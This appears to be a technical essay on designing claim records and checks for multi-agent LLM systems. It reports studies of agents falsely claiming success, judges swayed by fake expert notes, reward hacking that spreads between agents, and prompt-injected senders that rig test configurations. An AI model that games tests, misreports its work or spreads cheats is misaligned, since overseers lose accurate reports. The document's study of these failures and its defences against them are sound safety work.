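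Large commercial models also pass on testimony unchecked. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the safety assessment with internal records. The review, printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse multi-agent settings. The review gives no rate. It also doesn't record whether Opus 5 told users where the claims came from, which matters because an unchecked claim does much less harm if the message marks it as testimony.

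### Revision removes errors and facts

Passing text through several models can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score, which rises with the share of unsupported content, fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

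To explain this, Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next model's text. The models corrected 35% of the claims they tracked and weakened another 19%. They also deleted 11%, and made wrong or needlessly removed about 4% that had been right. Deleting a claim can lower a hallucination score even if nobody checked the claim.

The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, so part of the improvement may come from the change of model. A separate test covered all six orders. Chains ending with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped it, lowering its score by about 0.09.

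A coordinator that revises reports this way may therefore remove some of the tester's mistakes, but it may also remove the note about the three unsearched repositories. The release agent sees only the summary, so it can't restore the note.

### Unsupported claims passed through five models

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested chains in which each agent sees only what the previous one sent. They used claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based fact-checking dataset, that annotators had labelled as having too little evidence to support or refute them. Each claim went through five stages, and at each stage a model had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although no agent verified the claim or received new evidence.

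The models were Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, all small and with public weights. Some chains used one model for all five stages, and others used a different model at each stage, always in the same order. In the text-only condition, each agent received and returned plain prose. In the other, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of these as JSON. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times in each condition. A language model trained to compare sentences then classified how the meaning had changed.

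| After five stages | One model, text only | One model, with fields | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original claim kept, details added | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Only part of the claim kept | 3.9% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Original claim contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Original claim lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

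With one model and plain text, most of the loss of meaning happened at the first stage, after which only 74.7% of claims kept their meaning. In the mixed chain, the share fell from 79.3% to 41.6% when Mistral took over at stage four. Mistral was always at stage four, so the fall could be due to the model, its position or the earlier models' changes to the text.

The improvement with fields is large, but provenance may not have caused it, because the two conditions also differed in format. One asked for a prose summary, while the other had a slot for the claim's text, which a model could copy. The models seem to have done so. For the first three stages of the mixed chain with fields, the measured distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, which is what verbatim copying would produce. Separating the two explanations would require a third condition, with the claim in a JSON slot but no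 information about its support. Cao and Dou say future work should test the parts of their framework separately.

This weakness matters less for a message designer. If the benefit came from copying, messages should copy claims, which a program can do without error.

The fields survived less well than the claims. An output passed only if it was valid JSON and its status, source, evidence and history all matched what that agent had received. In the mixed chain, 100%, 100% and 99.7% of outputs passed at the first three stages, 64.6% at the fourth, which was Mistral's, and 99.9% at the fifth. Each stage was scored only against its own input, so the fifth figure doesn't mean that the fifth model recovered what Mistral had lost. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have kept every field at every stage.

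The same reasoning applies to the chains with one model, where between 84.3% and 93.6% of outputs passed at each stage. The range for dependent steps from the section on confidence gives the share of chains that passed at all five:

- at most 84.3%, if the failures all fell in the same chains;
- about 60%, if they were independent;
- at least 51.8%, if no chain failed twice.

A frontier model would probably copy short fields more reliably than these models did. But even if each stage succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, only about 90% of ten-stage chains would keep the fields intact.

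### A labelled field or an aside

Cao and Dou's agents had room to return everything. A summariser often doesn't, and it has to choose what to drop. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the way a doubt is written affects its chances. For each of 60 claims, Kwon wrote two notes with the same claim and the same doubt. One put the source and the degree of certainty in labelled fields, and the other put them in brackets after the claim:

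```
The Helsinki office owns the relationship
SOURCE: a colleague
CERTAINTY: rumor

The Helsinki office owns the relationship (per a colleague; rumor).
```

A model then compressed the note and seven unrelated ones into a total of either 25 or 12 words. A second model call, given only the compressed text and the claim, checked whether the text presented the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

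| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt kept, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt kept, aside in brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims on which fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims on which the aside did better | 2 | 8 |

Before running a replication on Haiku, Kwon wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction and a rule for judging it. The difference was 15.6 points, almost the same as before. Some of the gain came from keeping claims that Haiku would otherwise have dropped. At 25 words, though, the main change was that Haiku stored fewer claims as bare fact, 11% of those with fields compared with 28% of those with an aside.

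Further versions of the notes helped to show why. Adding labels raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Padding the aside with a neutral sentence didn't help either model, though it made that version the longest. Writing the doubt as full sentences preserved it about as well as using fields. Fields have the further advantage that a program can compare their values before and after summarising, whereas it has to interpret a sentence.

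Claims with conflicting sources did worst, and fields made almost no difference on Sonnet across the seven claims of this type. In one, the sales team named Helsinki as the office in charge while the account plan named Berlin. The format had a single slot for the source, so both had to go into one compressed clause. The sources field in a claim record is a list, so each source can have its own entry, and the sender can record the disagreement as an unknown. Kwon expects that giving sources more room would help but hasn't tested it.

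These results apply when space is very short, since Kwon found only a small effect at looser limits. They also come from two models by one company, and both model calls used the same model. Hand labels on 50 items agreed with the model's verdicts 86% of the time, but Kwon did the labelling. Still, Haiku lost the doubt in about 70% of cases with labelled fields, so a designer shouldn't ask a model to compress the fields.

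### Short notes or the full log

One way to avoid loss is to forward everything. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared this with shorter handoffs. They had a Qwen model start 75 software tasks and interrupted it at fixed points, such as its first edit or first test result, which gave 181 half-finished tasks. A second agent then continued from the same files, with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work. The table gives results for three models as the second agent, in the order Qwen, Gemma and Devstral. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

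| Information about the earlier work | Typical first prompt, in characters | Median events | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, files only | 7,200 | 99, 49, 175 | 46.4%, 42.5%, 34.3% |
| Full log | 87,000 | 41, 21, 73 | 52.5%, 49.2%, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 9,800 | 53, 33, 123 | 51.4%, 44.2%, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55, 39, 125 | 50.8%, 43.6%, 44.8% |

Any information about the earlier work saved agents a lot of effort. Agents with the full log took the fewest steps and used 50% to 59% fewer prompt tokens over the whole task than agents with only the files, even though they started with a far longer prompt. The notes saved a similar number of tokens, not counting the tokens used to write them. Only Devstral solved a clearly larger share of tasks with the notes.

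Structured notes did no better overall than free-form summaries. Code filled in some of the notes' fields, such as the changed files and the last test command and its result. A model filled in the rest. On one task KC and Budathoki examined, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the second agent failed, although it solved the task when given either the full log or the summary. On another task, only the full log led to a solution. On a third, only the structured notes did, because they included the bug, the relevant test and the remaining doubts about the fix.

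These cases favour sending a short record with a pointer to the log. The receiver can start from 10,000 characters instead of 87,000 and open the relevant part of the log when a field is unclear. KC and Budathoki didn't test this combination, so it is unclear whether agents would open the log often enough. Some of their agents trusted the notes too much and continued with the wrong approach, despite instructions to verify important claims.

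### Copying, rewording and merging

The coordinator's model should choose which claims to forward, and code should forward them. The model writes an identifier such as m207/c2, and the runtime attaches the stored record, including the assumptions, unknowns and check result. Because the model never retypes the fields, it can't drop or alter them. This also guards against the confidence laundering described earlier, because the tester's 85% and its open questions arrive together. If the receiver can't reach the store, the runtime sends a full copy with its signature.

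The coordinator can still write a paragraph for a person to read, with the identifier after each statement. It can still leave out a whole claim, but the runtime can catch the most harmful omissions by following the sources of every forwarded judgement. If the coordinator forwards c3, for example, the runtime attaches c1 and c2, whether or not the model included them.

Memory systems have begun to separate original text from generated text in a similar way. The software in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) stores verbatim evidence and generated claims as different types of record, and every claim must point to its evidence. But the passage a claim points to may not be enough to support it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined stored memories with this problem and found support for nearly 60% of them in the wider conversation.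 A reference should therefore lead to the whole record and its log, so that a receiver can read further if the excerpt is insufficient.

When the coordinator changes a claim's wording, it has to create a new record, with a new identifier and the old claim as its source. The runtime can enforce this by rejecting any claim whose text differs from the text stored under its identifier. The new record's check field starts as "none", because the old check tested a different statement. For example, if the coordinator rewrites c2 as "Nothing uses the invoices endpoint", the new claim also covers customers' own scripts, which the tester never searched for.

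Merging two claims also produces a new record. If the merged claim m is true only when all its parents p₁ to pₙ are true, its assumptions are

A(m) = A(p₁) ∪ … ∪ A(pₙ) ∪ N,

where N contains any that the merging agent adds. The runtime can work out most of the other fields too:

- The unknowns are those of all the parents, except any that another parent answers.
- The result is failed if any parent failed, passed if all passed, and otherwise undetermined. A parent without a check counts as undetermined.
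- The expiry time is the earliest among the parents, and the trust label is the lowest.
- The model states a new confidence, which can't be higher than that of the least certain parent.

Suppose the documentation agent's claim, m209/c1, is that outside partners have moved to version 2, and that it assumes they kept to the announced schedule. Merging this with the tester's c2 gives

```json
{
  "id": "c1",
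  "self_reported": {
    "text": "No service or partner calls /v1/invoices.",
    "kind": "absence",
    "sources": ["m207/c2", "m209/c1"],
    "added_assumptions": "none",
    "confidence_percent": 60
  },
  "inherited": {
    "assumptions": ["m207/a1", "m209/a1"],
    "unknowns": ["m207/u1", "m207/u2"],
    "result": "undetermined",
    "valid_until": "2026-12-05T14:09:40Z"
  }
}
```

The runtime writes everything under `inherited`. If the partners turn out to be behind schedule, a program can find this claim through m209/a1 and withdraw it, even though the coordinator never mentioned the schedule.

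These rules don't suit independent routes to the same conclusion, so the repository search and the traffic log, for example, still need separate records. Long chains build up long lists of assumptions. Shared identifiers make it possible to remove duplicates and let the receiver fetch the full text of only the assumptions it wants to examine.

Some rewording is unavoidable, for example when a coordinator summarises prose from an agent that doesn't use claim records. Software can then compare the new text with the old. FACTWASH does this with lists of words that signal negation, conditions, hedges and attribution. English has few ways to say "not" but far more ways to express doubt or credit a source. In text they hadn't been tuned on, the lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. When Kwon added forty phrases to catch a set of difficult examples, detection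 rose from 25% to 92% on that set but was only 14% on new examples of the same type.

A model judge has different weaknesses. On 44 real stored memories, FACTWASH found 95% of the bad ones, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%, with fewer false alarms. On 46 examples written to evade the word lists, FACTWASH found 58% and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 92%. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest running the word lists on every rewording and adding a model where the phrasing is unusual.

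FACTWASH can also compare successive versions of a text to find the step at which a hedge or a source disappeared. In Kwon's trial on three chains, the wording in one changed so much that the software could no longer match the sentences. It marked those steps as uncheckable instead of passing them. A runtime should likewise treat a sentence it can't match as a new, unchecked claim, and request the identifier of the original claim from the coordinator.

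## Writing the rules that receivers and judges enforce

The release agent can receive every field intact, read "undetermined", and release anyway. The company needs rules for what a record must contain before an action goes ahead. Ordinary code should apply as many of these rules as possible, since a model may miss a rule or generate a justification for breaking it.

### Running the cheapest checks first

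The release agent's runtime should run the checks in order of the resources they use, starting with the least demanding, because a record that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones.

| Step | Question | Who or what answers it | In the release example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | Is every required field there, with an allowed value? | Schema validator | c2 has all its fields |
| 2. Pointers | Does every cited source exist? | Lookup in the log | call44 exists |
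| 3. Receipts | Did the runtime sign the record, and is it unaltered? | Signature check | The receipt for call44 is valid |
| 4. Conditions | Do the recorded values meet the rule for this action? | Fixed program | The search covered 38 of 41 repositories, so it is incomplete |
| 5. Support | Does the evidence justify the claim? | Model or person | Could a text search miss a caller? |

A program can finish the first four steps in a fraction of a second. A model is slower and less consistent, so it should get only the question that a program can't answer. Its verdict may lower a claim's status but should never raise it. If a judge finds c2 convincing, c2 is still undetermined, because no one has searched the other three repositories.

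### Defaults for missing and self-reported fields

If the sender can't supply a missing field, the rules should treat that field as undetermined. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) shows what can happen without this default. Hu asked models to approve or refuse 40 risky requests, such as granting a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. The requests came with different notes about authorisation.

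| Note with the request | Approved by Qwen2.5-14B | Approved by Llama-3.1-8B | Approved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about authorisation | 75.1% | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Authorised, marked "unverified" | 8.9% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Authorised, no mark | 97.5% | 60.1% | 98.5% |
| Authorised, marked "verified" | 97.8% | 60.9% | 100% |

Once the "unverified" mark was gone, these models approved the requests about as often as if someone had verified the authorisation. Some of the other eight models behaved worse. Mistral-7B, for example, approved every request even with the mark in place.

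Hu also tried telling the models that an unverified authorisation was not enough. This removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it larger in a third, and led Llama to refuse many requests with verified authorisation. Naming the source didn't work as a substitute for the "unverified" mark either. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of requests marked "requester-reported", compared with 16% of those marked "unverified". Most of these models are small, but the fix doesn't depend on their size, because a program, rather than the model, can read the status field and block the action.

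The other default is that a self-reported check is never enough to authorize a high-stakes action, however confident the sender is. The company should list these actions in advance, because an agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to classify its own action as routine.

### Five possible responses

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The claim meets every condition for the intended action |
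| Accept as testimony | Only the sender's word supports the claim, but little depends on it |
| Ask | The sender probably has the missing information |
| Verify | The receiver can run a check that would settle the matter |
| Refuse | A check failed, or no affordable check would remove enough doubt |

A receiver that accepts a claim as testimony has to keep that tag when it passes the claim on. When it asks for support, it should request a particular record, not reassurance. For example, the instructions in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) let a model reviewing an agent's work request hidden records before it decides, but the model has to explain why it needs them. The instructions describe the retrieved material as "evidence, not a verdict", and the reviewer can't make another request afterwards, which prevents endless requests.

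Asking and verifying both put the action on hold. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026), cards record what an agent observed, what it documented and what remains unresolved, and a controller turns them into a decision that people can still reverse. But if the release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, holding it for a day may do more damage than a broken billing job. Each rule should therefore specify what happens if nobody answers in time.

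### How sure the release agent has to be

Suppose a good release gains G, a bad one costs L, and holding the release gains and costs nothing. If the release is safe with probability p, releasing it is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

on average. This is positive when

p > L / (L + G).

If the loss from a bad release is 20 times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. If the company can restore the endpoint within minutes, the loss might be only twice the gain, and the threshold falls to 2/3. Making an action easier to undo can therefore help more than another round of checks.

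The calculation needs a recalibrated probability, and past outcomes rarely give one precise enough for very high thresholds. With 140 settled claims, a success rate of 95% is uncertain by plus or minus nearly 4 percentage points. If the harm from a mistake is 1,000 times the benefit of being right, the threshold is about 0.999, and showing that a sender is that reliable would take roughly 3,000 settled claims, all of them true. For such actions, the company should require particular checks or a person's approval, whatever the confidence field contains.

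### The release message under these rules

The company's rule for removing an endpoint might look like this:

```
release only if
  c1 and c2 both have the attested result "passed"
  c1 names the commit that is about to go live
  c1 used the test command that the company set
  no claim has expired
  confidence in c3 is above 20/21
```

Claim c1 passes because the record is complete, the log contains call31, the receipt is valid, and the commit and command are the right ones.

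Claim c2 passes the first three steps but is undetermined at the fourth, because the search left out three repositories. The release agent should verify the claim instead of accepting it, since searching three more repositories takes little time. It shouldn't refuse the claim, because nothing contradicts it.

Claim c3 has to wait for c2, and its confidence is also too low. The tester put it at 80%, and the chance that all its premises hold is at most 85%. Even at 85%, releasing would lose an average of 0.15 × 20 − 0.85 = 2.15 times what a good release gains. The release agent therefore holds the release and searches the three repositories.

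The search alone won't be enough, because the tester gave the assumption that staging matches production a probability of 0.95. The chance that every premise holds can't exceed 0.95, which is just below the threshold, so the release agent also needs to run the comparison of the two systems. If clean results raise c2 to 0.98 and the staging assumption to 0.99, multiplying them by c1 gives 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.96, and the tester can restate c3 at a level that permits the release.

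We can use the same numbers to value these checks. Suppose that safe releases always pass and that a release that passes has a 96% chance of being safe. A release that starts with an 80% chance of being safe then has a 0.80/0.96 = 83% chance of passing. Each pass is worth an average of 0.96 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16 of a good release's gain, so checking a release is worthwhile if it uses up less than 0.83 × 0.16, or about 13%, of that gain.

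### What misleads a model judge

After a complete search, someone still has to decide whether a text search is good enough evidence for c2. A model that makes this decision, the fifth step, can be misled by the way a report is written.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents whose results a program could check against a database. In 36% of 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist. Five judge models then read a sample of transcripts under five sets of instructions. The highest AUROC any judge reached in separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's last message was removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification.

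The judges relied on confident language. Among failed runs, they gave higher success ratings to those in which the agent claimed success than to those in which it admitted failure. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, whereas a judge that recognised both kinds of run as failures would have scored about 0.5.

Advani reports similar trouble on a second benchmark, which had agents call programs. The best judge scored only 0.54, but this is weak evidence because every run in the comparison had failed, so even a perfect judge of success would have scored about 0.5. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o, and could read transcripts but not query the database.

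On the customer-service runs, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of transcripts, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it did considerably worse when moved from airline to retail tasks, so it is more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deciding whether a task succeeded. For high-stakes cases, Advani recommends checking the system's actual state. The telecom results suggest this could help a lot, although those tasks may differ in other ways too. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state, and only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% to 48% in airline and retail.

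A judge with tools to check the work can still be swayed by a false report of an expert's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let four models run code, inspect files and query databases before judging an agent's work. They then repeated each judgement with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because of the expert's supposed verdict.

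In 67% and 75% of these harmful reversals, respectively, the two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred. The smaller models more often stopped early or made up evidence. In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note had more influence if it stated a fault as fact than if it asked the judge to look for one, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". A domain expert had the most influence and an earlier model judge the least, but every source that asserted something shifted the results substantially. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

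*The Silent Judge* (2025) found a similar ranking among judges that had no tools. They favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then an ordinary person's, then a model's, then an unknown author's. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to those dated 1950. A sender who writes "verified by the security team" in the text of a claim may therefore sway a judge even if the team never checked it.

### What to hide from the judge

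Brown and colleagues tested several defences on Sonnet 4.6. The best was a single line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut harmful reversals from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%, but it also cut the note's helpful corrections of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion reduced harmful reversals only to 16%.

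These figures allow a rough comparison with hiding the note altogether. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time by itself, and the note always contradicts it, as in the experiment.

| What the judge sees | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The note | 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 72% |
| The note and the warning | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 78% |
| No note | 80% |

Hiding the note works better than the warning when the judge alone is right more than about 71% of the time. Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier reviews, because about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. A possible compromise is to have the judge record its own verdict before seeing the note, then let it change that verdict only if it names a new piece of evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this.

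The judge therefore shouldn't see the sender's name, its confidence, other judges' verdicts or any "verified" label. The runtime keeps these fields for its own rules and passes on only what the judge needs:

```
Claim:     No other service calls the endpoint /v1/invoices.
Evidence:  search-repos '/v1/invoices'
           41 of 41 repositories searched, 0 matches
Question:  How could the claim be false even if
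           this record is accurate?
```

A good answer would mention that a service might assemble the address while running. Any testimony in the evidence should keep its "unverified" mark, since Hu found that models readily treat unmarked claims as settled. The mark can make a judge too cautious. It cut Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%, but wrongly refusing an irreversible action is usually better than wrongly approving one.

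### Verified quotations and critics

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge that couldn't read the story. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% when a single model argued for one answer.

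The check exposed made-up quotations but not selective ones. Consultants defending a wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out those that disproved it. Of the errors human judges made after hearing a consultant, 74% arose partly because the judges couldn't access the missing evidence. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions, so the runtime should remove a quotation that doesn't match, not just label it.

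Later results suggest that some of the benefit came from showing the judge text it lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that situation with coding and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, where judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the proposer.

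In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a release team would need only one critique. The critic should be a stronger model than the judge and should write each objection as a claim record, so that a program can check the objection's sources before the judge reads it.

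### Track records

A receiver that can't check a claim might consider how often the sender has been right before. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that small models made little use of such records. They trained the models on questions where one sender had always been right and another always wrong, then swapped the two senders' reliability in the test. Accuracy usually changed little, which suggests that the models had judged the current answers by how plausible they looked.

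Splitting the task into two steps helped. The model first summarised each sender's record without seeing the current question or answers, then used the summary to answer. On one test with three deceptive senders and one that was always right, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.8%. But when the researchers made the reliable sender answer incorrectly, accuracy fell by more than 40%. The tests had only 40 or 90 questions each, and real senders are seldom always right or always wrong.

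A track record is a count of settled claims, so the runtime can calculate it without a model. It should keep a separate count for each kind of claim, because a tester that reads logs accurately may be poor at judging risk. The company can use these counts to recalibrate confidence and decide which senders to audit more often. A sender with a good record should still go through every required check, because otherwise an attacker who took over the most trusted agent would face the fewest checks.

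### How often to audit

The fifth step is too expensive for every routine claim, so the company may want to audit a random sample. Suppose a sender gains g when an unsupported source tag goes unnoticed and loses P when an audit catches it, while an honest "none" gains and costs nothing. If the company audits a share a of claims, an unsupported tag is worth

(1 − a)g − aP

on average. It doesn't pay when

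a > g / (g + P).

If the penalty for an unsupported tag is nine times the gain, the company has to audit more than 10% of claims to make bluffing unprofitable. If each audit catches only half of the unsupported tags, it has to audit more than 20%. This is also a reason to accept "none" without penalty. If records are rejected for honest answers, there is more to gain from bluffing, and the company has to audit more.

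This reasoning applies to a supplier whose contract includes penalties, but it applies to a model only during training, and only if the audit result affects its reward. Those audits must also be unpredictable, because a model that can tell which claims the company will audit may learn to be honest only about those. After training, a penalty doesn't change the model's weights. A warning in the prompt might influence the model, but a designer shouldn't count on it.

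A company can still use audits to measure how often a deployed model cites sources that don't support its claims. If the model attaches unsupported tags to 20 claims and the company audits 10% of claims at random, the chance of sampling at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The company can then restrict, replace or retrain the model.

### Training models against the checks

A model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing what the designer wanted. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they gave a small model an extra reward for naming the most reliable sender. The model could see the current answers as well as past ones, and it learned to guess the sender from clues in the current ones. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% without the extra reward to 62.2% with it. When the model had to name the sender before seeing the current answers, the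 same reward raised accuracy to 81.1%.

Optimising a sender to convince a judge is also risky. Khan and colleagues had consultants write up to 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. The judge became less accurate as the number of versions increased, because the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, where an opponent could reply, selecting persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate. They selected among finished arguments and did not train the models, but training on a judge's approval would also push senders towards persuasive arguments.

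A developer that trains agents to write claim records should reward results that a program can confirm, such as whether the cited call returned the stated number. If the reward has to include a model judge, a critic should answer the sender. The developer should also keep some checks out of training. If claims pass the training checks more often but don't pass the held-out checks more often, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training checks without making better claims.

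### Naming who does the checking

A team with good rules can still leave a check undone because every agent expects another to do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders on the same tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

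With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. So a team that does well on one task may not be safe on another.

On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers or a group chat didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions focused on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. It closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6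 on the recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they compared the teams with what a single agent chose, not with an independent standard of safety. Still, the release example has the same weakness. The records show that nobody searched three repositories, but not whose job it was. The rules should therefore give every undetermined result to a named agent, with a deadline and a default:

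```json
{
  "claim": "m207/c2",
  "to_do": "Search the three remaining repositories.",
  "responsible": "release",
  "due": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
  "if_late": "hold the release"
}
```

The deadline falls before c2 expires. The release agent may pass the search to an agent with access to the repositories, but it remains responsible for getting the result and must have the authority to hold the release until it has the result.

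## What the checks guarantee against careless, overclaiming and hostile senders

A release agent that applies every rule can still act on a false claim. How well the checks protect it depends on what is wrong with the sender, or with the software that records the sender's work.

| What is wrong | Fields that still hold | What gets through | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender is careless | All attested fields | A real check of the wrong thing | Taking the criterion from the original request |
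| The sender overclaims | All attested fields | Claims whose scope no log measures | Having the runtime calculate coverage |
| Injected instructions control the sender | Attested fields, if the recorder is out of its reach | Selected evidence, and any request its grants allow | Narrow grants, and checks that the receiver runs itself |
| Several senders err or cheat together | Each sender's attested fields | The same false claim from all of them | Hidden tests, and evidence of a different kind |
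| The recorder is corrupted | Only what another party recorded | Anything the recorder invents or leaves out | A second record that the first recorder can't change |

### One bad sender

A careless sender often does real work and then overstates the result. Of the false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues found in coding agents' reports, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one in the pull request. Attested fields would have been accurate here, because the tests did pass and the push did succeed. To catch the error, the receiver has to compare the branch in the record with the branch in the request.

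Even a careful sender will make false claims if its tools mislead it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 results. For 1920, the tool reported "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave three model judges 30 false answers based on outputs that left out a search limit, a total or the fact that a number was an estimate. The judges accepted the answers in all 90 verdicts, but rejected them in all 90 when the outputs included the missing facts. A receipt wouldn't have helped, because the misleading output was exactly what the tool returned. Search tools should therefore report their limits and totals, and the runtime should copy these into the check field, as it does with "38 of 41" in c2.

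The receiver can detect an overclaim by checking it against the runtime's log, provided the log measures the same thing. For example, a list of opened files would have exposed the false claims of complete review that Smyth and colleagues recorded. A statement such as "I considered the risk to customers" can't be checked against any log, so the receiver should treat it as testimony.

A sender under the control of injected instructions is harder to handle, because an attacker chooses everything it does. Ghosh designed PCM for an attacker who selects which records to show, names the agent's calls and edits any file the agent can write. Such an attacker could have the tester name a harmless file read `refund-81-approved`, ask a person to approve it, and then cite that approval for a refund. The attacker could also edit the test configuration so that `make test-all` runs no tests and still returns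 zero. The attested fields would be accurate, but they would describe events the attacker had arranged. The company should run the tests from a clean copy of the code, with a configuration the tester can't edit.

### Cheating that spreads

Agreement between several agents may not protect against one bad sender, because agents that can see each other's work may copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

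Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. The "accepted" label may work as permission, but the code also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with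 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

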